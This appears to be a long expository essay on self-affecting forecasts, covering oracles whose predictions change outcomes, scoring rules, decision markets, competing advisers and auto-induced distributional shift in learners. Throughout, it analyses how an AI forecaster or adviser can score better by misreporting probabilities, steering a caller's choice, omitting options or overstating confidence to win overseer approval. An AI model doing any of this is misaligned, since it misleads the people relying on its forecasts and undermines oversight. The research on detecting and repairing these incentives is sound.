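Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Heitzig's reaction function is

*f*(*p*) = *p* + (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9)(*αp* + *β*), with *α* = −25/12 and *β* = −25/36.

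Its fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. No forecast can make success certain or impossible, since *f*(*p*) runs only from 0.05 to 0.95.

Heitzig doesn't calculate how the answers would score, but his formula makes that possible. Suppose the forecaster loses points according to squared error: the square of the gap between its forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If it reports *p* and the actual probability is then *q*, the expected error is

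*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right measures how wrong the report is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Normally the report doesn't affect the event, so the forecaster can't change the second term and does best by reporting *q* honestly, which makes the first term zero. This is why squared error is a *proper scoring rule*. When the report does affect the event, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by choosing a report that makes the event less uncertain.

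| Reported chance of success | Actual chance after the report | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The two extreme reports are false, yet they score best, ahead of all three true ones. Telling the founder that she will certainly succeed overstates her chances by five percentage points, and telling her that she will certainly fail understates them by the same amount. These two reports also score equally, although the first leaves her with a 95% chance of success and the second with a 5% chance. Any slight tendency in the forecaster, including an accidental result of training, could therefore determine which chance she gets.

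This meets the third condition from the first section, that the score depends on how the report influences the caller. Suppose the founder and her investors ignored the report and her chances stayed at 40%, the figure Heitzig uses for an oracle that gives no answer. The best report would then be 40%, with an expected error of 0.24. Extreme reports score best only because people react to them, and a per-call objective wouldn't change that.

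A designer could require the oracle to report a fixed point, which would rule out the false extremes. But 10% and 90% would still tie, each with an expected error of 0.09. Small changes in the reaction function would break the tie, and the oracle would report whichever fixed point was closer to 0% or 100%, regardless of the founder's interests. If the lower fixed point were 12% instead of 10%, its expected error would rise to about 0.106 and the oracle would report 90%. If instead the upper one were 88%, the oracle would report 10%.

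Changing the scoring rule can also change the founder's prospects. The logarithmic score, which developers use in a slightly different form to train language models, gives an unlimited penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so the forecaster avoids 0% and 100%. With Heitzig's reaction function, the best report under this score is about 97.5%, which gives the startup roughly a 94% chance of survival. The high report is best only because the reaction function's curve is shaped slightly differently at its two ends. Choosing between two standard scoring rules can therefore affect whether the company survives, which the person choosing would not expect.

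### Why honest reports lose

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem also arises with scoring rules other than squared error, and even when there is only one fixed point. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that has that probability as its only fixed point, yet gives a higher score to a different report. This is true even though, in their example, a change in the report always produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability.

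Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if the forecaster reports 60%, and each point the report moves above or below that shifts the actual chance by half a point in the same direction. Then 60% is the only report that matches the actual chance once announced, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A report of 100% raises the actual chance to 80%, so it is off by 20 points, but its expected squared error is 0.20, the lowest of any report.

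The proof starts with one report in a world where every report comes true exactly. A forecaster can then choose how predictable the world will be, and a strictly proper scoring rule always gives some other reports a better score than the original. The proof next weakens people's reaction slightly, so that only the original report comes true exactly. The advantage of a better-scoring report shrinks gradually as the reaction weakens, so it remains if the change is small enough.

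A second theorem shows how common this is. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under fairly mild assumptions about the draw, there is zero probability that the best report is a fixed point with probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%. The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Starting from a fixed point, a small misreport worsens the expected score in proportion to the square of its size, but the benefit from moving the outcome grows in direct proportion to its size, so the benefit is larger when the misreport is small enough. Exceptions arise where small changes in the report don't affect the outcome, or where a small shift in the outcome wouldn't improve the score. With squared error and two outcomes, the second exception occurs only at 50%.

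Small influence does limit the damage. Write *G*(*p*) for the expected score of an honest report when *p* is the true distribution, *g*(*p*) for the slope of *G*, *γ* for its minimum curvature at *p*, and *Df*(*p*) for how strongly outcomes respond to changes in the report. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best report satisfies

‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ ‖*Df*(*p*)‖ · ‖*g*(*p*)‖ / *γ*.

The left side is the distance between the report and the truth it produces. A steeper *G* increases the reward for moving the outcome, and a more strongly curved *G* increases the penalty for misreporting.

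With squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the report and the actual probability can't exceed the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. If each point of the report moves the actual probability by 0.2 points, the best report is at most 10 points wrong. It reaches that limit when the fixed point is 87.5%, where the best report is 100% and the actual chance is 90%. With the fixed point at 60%, the same influence produces a report of about 63.3% and an actual chance of about 60.7%, an error that might be too small to bother anyone who used the forecast.

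### What a better scoring rule can repair

For questions with two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired if they know how strongly people can react. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential scoring rule, whose curvature is very large compared with its slope.

A rule of this kind makes accuracy matter far more for some probabilities than for others. Suppose the outcome can move by as much as the report does. By the paper's formula, a rule that keeps the error below about 3.5 percentage points makes accuracy near two-thirds about 10 times as important as accuracy near one-half. If the error must stay below 0.7 points, the ratio is about 130,000. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI trained under such a rule might learn to forecast well in one range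 and badly in the other. A further theorem shows that every rule with the same guarantee makes the importance of accuracy uneven in this way.

The repaired rule also still scores some fixed points higher than others. Because *G* is convex (curves upward), the best-scoring fixed point is always either the highest or the lowest, so the startup's oracle would never choose 80%. With the exponential rule, it would choose the fixed point that gives the highest probability to whichever outcome the designer listed first. It would report a chance of success near 90% if "success" came first and near 10% if "failure" did. A designer who knew this could use it to help the founder, but one who didn't might unintentionally determine her chances by the order in which they listed the outcomes.

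The repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in that case, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given strength. As the influence gets weaker, the worst-case error under any rule shrinks at best in proportion to it.

Roughly, this is because with two outcomes, the forecaster can misreport only by moving a single probability up or down. With three, it can misreport in one direction to push events in another. For example, in a three-way election, shifting some probability from the second candidate to the third might frighten voters into supporting the first. To prevent this, the rule would have to penalize misreporting sharply in every direction, and no rule can do so everywhere.

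Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions doesn't avoid the problem if the forecaster answers all three and is scored on the total. The sum of three proper scores is itself a proper score for the whole question, so the theorem still applies.

### How large the errors get

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to measure how far the best reports can be from the truth under squared error. For two outcomes, they used linear reaction functions and varied the slope and the fixed point. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst errors matched their theoretical upper bound. At steeper slopes the worst errors were smaller, because almost any report comes close to making itself true.

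For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the best report and the distribution it produced averaged 0.100, and half of the cases fell between about 0.042 and 0.138. An error of 0.100 could mean putting one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. The best report was farther from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average, because a misreport also moves the outcome. The position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did, though less reliably.

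These figures come from a toy model that assumes the forecaster knows exactly how people will react. Someone forecasting a real bank run would have only a rough idea of how depositors would respond to a forecast of 60% or 70%. If the forecaster misjudged that response, trying to shift the outcome could leave it worse off than reporting honestly. The model's random linear functions also may not resemble people's actual reactions. The simulations therefore give a sense of how much a very well-informed forecaster might gain by misreporting, but they don't measure how often existing forecasters do it.

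### Reaching a fixed point without choosing it

The forecaster in these theorems accounts for the outcome each report would cause when it compares reports. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider methods that treat the outcome as unaffected by the report each time they improve it. In one, the forecaster announces a probability, sees what probability results, announces that instead, and repeats. If the reports settle, they settle on a fixed point, because any other report would be replaced by a different one.

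In Heitzig's startup example, a first forecast of 40% leads to an actual chance of 31%. Forecasting 31% then lowers the chance to 23%, forecasting 23% lowers it to 17%, and the sequence continues down to 10%. Any first forecast below 80% ends at 10%, and any above 80% ends at 90%. The final forecast is honest, and the method doesn't favor 10% or 90% to improve its score. But a cautious first forecast of 40% leaves the founder with a 10% chance of success, and the method can't detect that a first forecast above 80% would have given her a 90% chance.

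The mathematician in Demski's story was also right that such a process may never settle. Suppose people always do the opposite of what they hear, so that a forecast of *p* makes the chance 1 − *p*. A first report of 30% leads to 70%, which leads back to 30%, and the cycle repeats. If the forecaster instead moved only part of the way toward the latest result each time, the forecast would approach its fixed point of 50%.

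These methods help clarify the dispute between John_Maxwell and Finnveden. Standard gradient training computes each adjustment as though the forecasts had no influence on outcomes, even when they do. A predictor trained this way can drift to a fixed point without ever comparing one with another, much as Maxwell's dualist would. By contrast, when a search tries out variants in the world and keeps the best scorer, the scores include each variant's influence. Finnveden expected that kind of search to find fixed points, but the results on optimal reports imply that it would usually move past them to reports that score better. With enough trials, the startup's oracle would end up reporting 0% or 100%.

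Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets can also produce nearly honest forecasts, as long as each trader has little weight in the market's prediction. A small trader can barely move the published forecast, so it has little to gain by trying to change what people do. The economist's worry applies when one trader, or one strategy inside the machine, has enough weight for its bet to influence the event.

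## An adviser whose forecasts decide which action is taken

The startup founder received one forecast, and people's reactions to it changed her chances. A caller can instead ask for a separate forecast for each option. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a forecast affects the world through the reaction to it, so a forecast made on the assumption of a particular reaction no longer changes what it predicts. But the forecasts still determine which option the caller takes, so the adviser can also improve its score by influencing that choice.

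### Two projects

Suppose a company can fund project A, which would succeed with probability 0.6, or project B, which would succeed with probability 0.1. It asks an adviser for both probabilities and funds the project with the higher forecast. It then scores the adviser by squared error on that project alone, since nobody finds out whether the other would have succeeded.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project funded | Expected squared error | Actual chance of success |
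|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | B | 0.35 | 10% |

The adviser scores best in the second row. Its forecast for A is badly wrong, but the company never funds A, so it never tests that forecast. If the adviser overstates B instead, as in the third row, the company also funds B, but it then tests the false forecast.

As with the startup, an honest forecast scores better the further the actual chance is from 50%, so the adviser scores best when the company funds the more predictable project. Honesty would give the best score if A had a 95% chance of success, but if B were certain to fail, the adviser could get a perfect score by steering the company to B. This steering happens within one call, so a per-call objective does not prevent it.

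### Markets that cancel the untested bets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which apply the same procedure to many advisers at once. Traders bet on the result of each option in a separate market. The caller takes the option with the best market forecast and cancels all bets on the others. *Futarchy* is the use of such markets to make collective decisions. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that if the market does not favor a policy, the market shuts down because the event traders were betting on can no longer happen.

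*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit the cancelled bets. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market forecasts is more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a chance of 2/3 and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

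The market rewards traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader corrects the forecast for solar and leaves the forecast for wind unchanged, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, which the trader considers the worse option, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

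Solar is slightly more predictable than wind here, but the trader would have the same motive if it weren't. The trader is paid for correcting an error and can correct one only in the solar market.

### What no scoring formula can do

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the caller always takes the option with the best forecast, no *symmetric* scoring rule can guarantee that the adviser will forecast the best option honestly and the caller will take it. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so the designer does not have to specify which ones are good.

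The two projects show why. A symmetric rule gives an honest forecast of 10% the same expected score as an honest forecast of 90%. If the rule also rewards accuracy strictly, both score better than an honest forecast of 60%. Replacing squared error with another symmetric rule changes the size of the adviser's gain from steering the company to B but doesn't eliminate it.

Getting honest forecasts for every option is harder still. Suppose two advisers agree about A but disagree about B, and the company is certain to fund A. Both advisers then expect the same score from any given pair of forecasts, so the score can't give each a reason to report their own view of B. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every option only if the caller has some chance of taking each one, whatever the forecasts are. There are exceptions with a single adviser, but only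 for rare sets of forecasts, and Chen and colleagues doubt they would be useful in practice.

The difficulty disappears if the caller can check the relevant outcome whichever action they take. For example, someone who asks whether to take an umbrella can see whether it rained even if they left the umbrella at home. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives a scoring rule for such cases that values the recommended action against the actual outcome, even if the caller did something else.

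### Choosing at random and weighting the score

Chen and colleagues repair decision markets by having the caller choose at random, with some chance of taking each option. The caller then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option taken:

score = *s*(*p*ₐ, outcome) / *R*(*a*).

Here *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule, *p*ₐ is the forecast for option *a*, and *R*(*a*) is the caller's probability of choosing that option.

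Suppose the company funds the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. Each tested forecast's error is divided by the probability that the forecast would be tested. That probability cancels out in the expected total, so each forecast contributes its full expected error.

| Forecasts for A and B | Contribution from A | Contribution from B | Expected weighted error |
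|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) = 0.24 | 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.1 × (0.5425 / 0.1) = 0.5425 | 0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) = 0.09 | 0.6325 |

The lie about A now raises the adviser's expected error by 0.3025, the square of the lie's size. Random choice without the weighting would not be enough to deter the lie, because the company would test it only one time in ten. The expected error would then be 0.225 for honest forecasts and about 0.135 for the lie.

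Chen and colleagues compare the caller to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is more likely to grade, they will neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being graded and give more weight to the unlikely ones when they are graded.

Sometimes funding B to get honest forecasts lowers the company's overall chance of success from 60% to 55%. If the company funded B only 1% of the time, its chance of success would be 59.5%, but it would have to multiply the score on B by 100. An adviser who honestly gave B a 10% chance would then lose 81 points if the company funded B and B succeeded.

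Some options are too dangerous to take even 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to sometimes choose a bad option may not be credible, since the caller has an incentive to break it after reading the forecasts. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training an AI adviser would take very large amounts of data if some of those probabilities were very small.

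Wang and Pfeiffer propose decision markets in which the caller can always take the option that looks best. These markets score forecasts against proxies instead of the eventual outcomes. The idea comes from *peer prediction*, which rewards people for truthful answers that nobody can check directly.

Even with random choice and weighting, Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers only traders who consider nothing beyond the score for their current forecast. A trader who can trade again may gain by misleading the others and later collecting a reward for correcting them. An objective limited to the current call would prevent this.

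### Paying the adviser by the result

Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't apply if the scoring rule rewards good outcomes. For example, the company could give the adviser one point if the funded project succeeds, and subtract the forecast's squared error whether or not it succeeds. Honest forecasts would earn an expected 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 points, while steering the company to B would earn an expected 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 at most.

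In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results, and a caller who follows the recommendation. They show that every scoring rule that never rewards the expert for dishonesty amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the caller's project.

The rule of one point minus squared error fits this description. Suppose each share pays one point if the funded project succeeds. Forecasting a probability *p* is then equivalent to buying 2*p* shares for a total of *p*² points. Each additional share costs more than the last. An adviser who recommends A buys shares until the next one would cost 0.6 points, and ends up with 1.2 shares. The number of shares shows the adviser's estimate, and owning them gives the adviser a reason to recommend the better project.

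The company learns which project is best and how likely it is to succeed, but it can't rely on the forecast for the other one. If projects can have more than two results, the company also remains unaware of much about the recommended project. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and its expected value, apart from any private evidence the caller will see.

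For example, suppose the best project has a 40% chance of earning nothing, a 20% chance of earning $5 million and a 40% chance of earning $10 million. The adviser could claim that it has a 5% chance of earning nothing, a 90% chance of earning $5 million and a 5% chance of earning $10 million. Average earnings are $5 million under both descriptions, so the adviser would expect the same payment for either. But a company that couldn't survive a year without earnings would want to know that the chance of earning nothing is 40% rather than 5%.

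Rewarding the adviser for accurate details as well would distort the recommendation. A steady project would earn more of this reward than a volatile one because its results are easier to predict. If the volatile project were better by only a small margin, the extra reward would exceed the adviser's share of that margin, and the adviser would recommend the steady project.

A caller can sometimes get the details from someone who has no influence on the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an arrangement in which one expert knows the best action and is paid in proportion to its result. A second expert predicts what that action will lead to and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The second expert cannot gain by steering the caller, because the first expert's recommendation determines the choice.

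When several experts might each change the decision, the caller can't let any of them profit from the project's failure, so none can be allowed to bet against it. The caller also can't pay experts according to how much their reports changed the forecast, as a prediction market does. An expert whose information turns out to be useless may therefore earn as much as one whose information changed the decision.

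To use any of these rules, the caller has to put a value on every result. Hudson objects that people often can't do this, and that the method can fail if the result changes what the caller values or how honestly they report it.

### Advisers in competition

Hudson's solution keeps a symmetric scoring rule and lets the caller always take the best option, but uses at least two advisers. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. With two advisers and squared error, each adviser's score is the other's squared error minus its own.

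If both advisers forecast the two projects honestly, the company funds A and each adviser scores 0. Leading the company to fund B instead would make both advisers more accurate by the same amount, so neither would gain.

The choice rule also matters. Hudson's main theorem uses an *optimistic* caller, who believes the most favorable forecast for each option and then takes the best-looking one. This prevents the advisers from settling on a shared lie:

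- If both forecast 0.05 for A, the company funds B. Either adviser can then switch to an honest forecast of 0.6, which gets A funded and earns that adviser 0.3025 at the other's expense.
- If both forecast 0.7 for B, the company again funds B. Either can switch to an honest 0.1 for B while the other's forecast still gets it funded, and so gain 0.36.

The theorem is that in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no adviser can gain by changing its own), the caller takes the best option and every adviser forecasts that option honestly. Honest forecasts from everyone are always an equilibrium. An equilibrium can also include lies about the other options, as long as they don't let a competitor gain by changing its report. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get this guarantee by accident.

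A caller can average all the forecasts instead of ignoring the less favorable ones. With two advisers, the guarantee still holds if the caller's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, but with three it can fail. Suppose B's chance of success were 0.55, and all three advisers forecast 0 for A and 0.55 for B. Even if one adviser changed its forecasts to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be about 0.33 and 0.37, and the company would still fund B. No adviser can gain by correcting the false forecast for A on its own, though two could gain by doing so together. Hudson shows that the guarantee holds again if advisers can coordinate in this way, or if the caller occasionally leaves one adviser out of the average at random.

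Competition also makes random choice safer. Under certain conditions on the choice rule, an optimistic caller can randomize among only the options they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, and still get honest forecasts for all those options. This avoids the risk of choosing a disastrous option, which the caller would have to accept under Chen and colleagues' method.

The proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, an adviser can gain by steering the caller toward a project that a competitor has misjudged. Suppose the true chances are 60% for A and 10% for B. Adviser 1 knows both, while adviser 2 is right about A but believes that B has a 50% chance. If both report what they believe, the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, the company funds A, and both score 0. But if adviser 1 forecasts 0 for A and 0.11 for B, the averages become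 0.3 and 0.305, so the company funds B and adviser 1's expected score is about 0.16.

An optimistic caller would not be misled by this particular lie, because it would still use adviser 2's forecast of 60% for A. But if adviser 2 mistakenly gave B a 70% chance, the caller would fund B and ignore adviser 1's honest warning.

Hudson tested the scheme in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately made training account for how each forecast would affect the simulated caller's choice, so the models could learn to manipulate it. Models trained for ordinary accuracy became very accurate about whichever action the caller took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the caller's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the caller's results both kept improving.

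In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the caller. Some then competed against a slightly different forecast from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. This reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the caller's choice. Competing against an identical forecast worked about as well as that training. The results suggest that advisers need not agree exactly for the method to work, but advisers with separate sources of information might differ more than two variants of one model.

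### Advisers with a stake in the choice

All these guarantees assume that the adviser cares only about its score. Suppose both of Hudson's advisers also get a benefit worth 0.4 points whenever the company funds B. If both falsely forecast 0.05 for A, an adviser that switched to the truth would gain 0.3025 in score but lose 0.4 when the company funded A, so neither would gain by switching alone. Zero-sum scoring cancels the advisers' common interest in predictable results, but not a common interest in B itself, and two copies of one model could easily have the same interests.

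In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier considers human experts of this kind and proposes compensating them for the benefit they lose when the caller makes a decision they like less. In the example, each adviser would receive 0.4 points whenever the company funded A. The company would have to know how much the advisers valued B, and an AI's developers may not know this about their own system. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast, but the choice between two projects does affect it.

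*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that must report its confidence before acting and is rewarded for a task only if its overseer approves the action. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success and the overseer approves any action with a reported confidence of 80% or above. Reporting 80% instead of 60% adds 0.04 to the agent's expected squared error. If approval is worth more than that to the agent, it will overstate its confidence.

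Lovén and colleagues prove that when some tasks exceed the agent's reliable ability, it can't always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without asking for permission. With a fixed approval threshold, it can fully achieve any two of these. Chen and colleagues' repair doesn't work here because the designer can't rescale the reward for acting, which is part of the agent's own objective rather than a payment.

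Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, in which they generated several answers from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. The results supported all five of their hypotheses, and they repeated the test on two more families of models. This kind of selection can show how a given objective affects reported confidence, but not how strongly existing assistants value acting without permission.

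### Options that the adviser proposes

The theorems also assume that the list of options is given, but many callers ask a planner to suggest options as well as evaluate them. An adviser that writes the list can leave A out, as the printer search left out the cheaper model.

The repairs differ in how they affect which options the adviser lists. Under Chen and colleagues' weighting, the honest adviser's expected error is the sum of the errors for all listed options. This is 0.33 for a list with both projects and 0.09 for a list with only B, so the adviser does better by omitting A. Under Hudson's rule, honest advisers with the same knowledge score 0 whatever is on the list, so they have no reason to include or omit A. An adviser with shares in the result has a reason to suggest A, provided the payment measures what the company wants.

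Even when a list includes every option, a forecast can influence the outcome if the options aren't specific enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy one restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, which would make the forecast come true. Listing each dish as a separate option would remove this influence but make the list much longer.

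Hudson shows that a caller can search a long list by comparing half of the remaining options with the other half at each step, so a thousand options would take about 10 comparisons. The forecasts at one step affect which questions the caller asks next. The advisers can't gain from this because the score is zero-sum, so they expect to score 0 at every later step whichever half the caller keeps.

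## Learners trained one step at a time that change their later inputs

Developers can also discourage planning across calls by training a system one step at a time, so that each adjustment depends only on the current step's result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* and found that changing the training procedure can make it fail, even when the objective stays the same.

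Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender, a program that tries to predict which articles readers will click. It can become more accurate by learning more about its readers, but its accuracy also rises if unpredictable readers leave or if those who stay come to like only one kind of article. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm prevents many of the crashes it predicts.

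An incentive is *hidden* from a learner if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A weak learner may miss an incentive that a stronger one would find, so Krueger and colleagues designed two tests simple enough that any learner will respond to the incentive unless it is hidden from that learner. In both tests, the learner can do better later by doing worse now.

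### Predicting two numbers

In the first test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers each round. The first number depends on a hidden state *s*. When *s* is 0, the number is 0, and when *s* is 1, it comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The second number always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner's loss is its squared error.

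The best prediction for the current round is 0 for both numbers, whatever the state. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the next round's state is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes σ² from the next round's. A learner that always predicts 0 has an expected error of 1 + σ² per round, while one that always predicts slightly over 0.5 for the second number has about 1.25. Over many rounds, the false prediction therefore gives a lower expected error if σ² is above 0.25. A learner that counts only the current round's error should never make it.

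### Playing against one's own last move

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner plays against its own choice from the previous round, which it can't observe.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
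| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is better if the learner weights the next round more than half as much as the present one. A learner that gives the next round no weight should always defect.

A learner therefore passes this test by defecting, which may seem odd given the names of the moves. One that mostly cooperates fails, because it gives up reward now to improve its later situation.

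The learner's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely, and gave later rewards no weight.

### Keeping the best learners

Learners given ordinary one-step training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. Every *T* steps, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the size of each training update. Population-based training is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an outer loop adjusts or selects learners while an inner loop trains them.

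With this outer loop, large populations often failed both tests. Krueger and colleagues plot failure rates for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Larger populations failed more often because they are more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for selection to copy. More frequent selection also led to more failures.

A long interval would obviously let selection favor foresight, but the failures also occurred when *T* was 1. Selection then depended on only one round's reward, and defecting always earns more in that round. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its score is likely to include the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

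They illustrate the start of this process with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The payoffs determine what happens next, assuming no other random changes:

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Replacement afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a defector |
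| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |

Defection raises a learner's score for one round and spreads to one other learner. Both defectors then score below the cooperators, and selection replaces them within a few rounds. None of the learners predicts anything or gives weight to later rounds.

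To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized total reward over the last *T* rounds. This produced cooperation only when *T* was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time span was responsible. Evan Hubinger later published code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma test.

### A one-step learner without an outer loop

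A learner can also fail without selection among copies. Krueger and colleagues tested *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They gave future rewards no weight, formed the estimates by averaging past rewards, and had the learner choose at random 10% of the time.

If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But its previous move usually matches its present one, so the −1/2 for defecting twice and the 0 for cooperating twice count for more in the averages. The two actions can then look about equally good.

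In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for cooperation and defection both hovered around −0.07. When the learner tried defecting after a stretch of cooperation, it earned 1/2, which raised the estimate for defection. It might then switch to defecting, but each further defection earned −1/2 and lowered that estimate until it fell below the estimate for cooperation.

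In the other 20 runs, the learner settled on defection, with an estimate of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. A learner that prefers to defect does so 95% of the time, counting its random choices, so its average reward for defecting is 0.95 × (−1/2) + 0.05 × 1/2 = −0.45.

To produce the failure, Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one made-up memory of earning −1/2 for defecting twice in a row, and set the move before the first round to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always came to defect. With it, some runs still showed cooperation after 50,000 steps, although Krueger and colleagues hadn't proved that it would last forever.

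### Simulated news readers

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulation with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, it picks a reader at random, favoring the more loyal types. The recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks an article according to their interests. Readers of that type then become more or less loyal, depending on how much they like the top article, and more interested in its topic.

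The recommenders were small neural networks trained to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, a population of 20 recommenders ran with selection and another ran without it. Selection happened every ten steps and favored accuracy.

With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the readers changed faster, and the readers' interests changed more overall. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

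A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it shows them more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders from the selected populations caused more change than the others. Below 60%, they caused less, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could benefit from the effect.

In the simulation, every top article increases interest in its topic, so readers' interests shift whatever the recommender does. The experiment measures how much selection adds to that shift. The pattern held only if the types of reader began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and it does not estimate how much real news sites change their readers.

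### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, prevents a learner from benefiting from its own investment. It places *N* learners in *N* copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If *N* is larger than the interval between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, suppose every learner but one defects. The cooperator arrives in a copy where the previous learner defected, and scores −1. The next learner to arrive there defects and scores 1/2, while the remaining defectors score −1/2. Cooperating gives the cooperator the lowest score and one of its competitors the highest, so selection removes the cooperator.

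Swapping also breaks the link that misled Q-learning, because the previous move in each copy now comes from a different learner. With swapping, no Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative behavior. In the population-based tests, swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

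Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. The copies began with identical readers but diverged, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Swapping mostly made learning harder when there was no selection, and it had no clear effect on how fast or how far the readers changed when there was.

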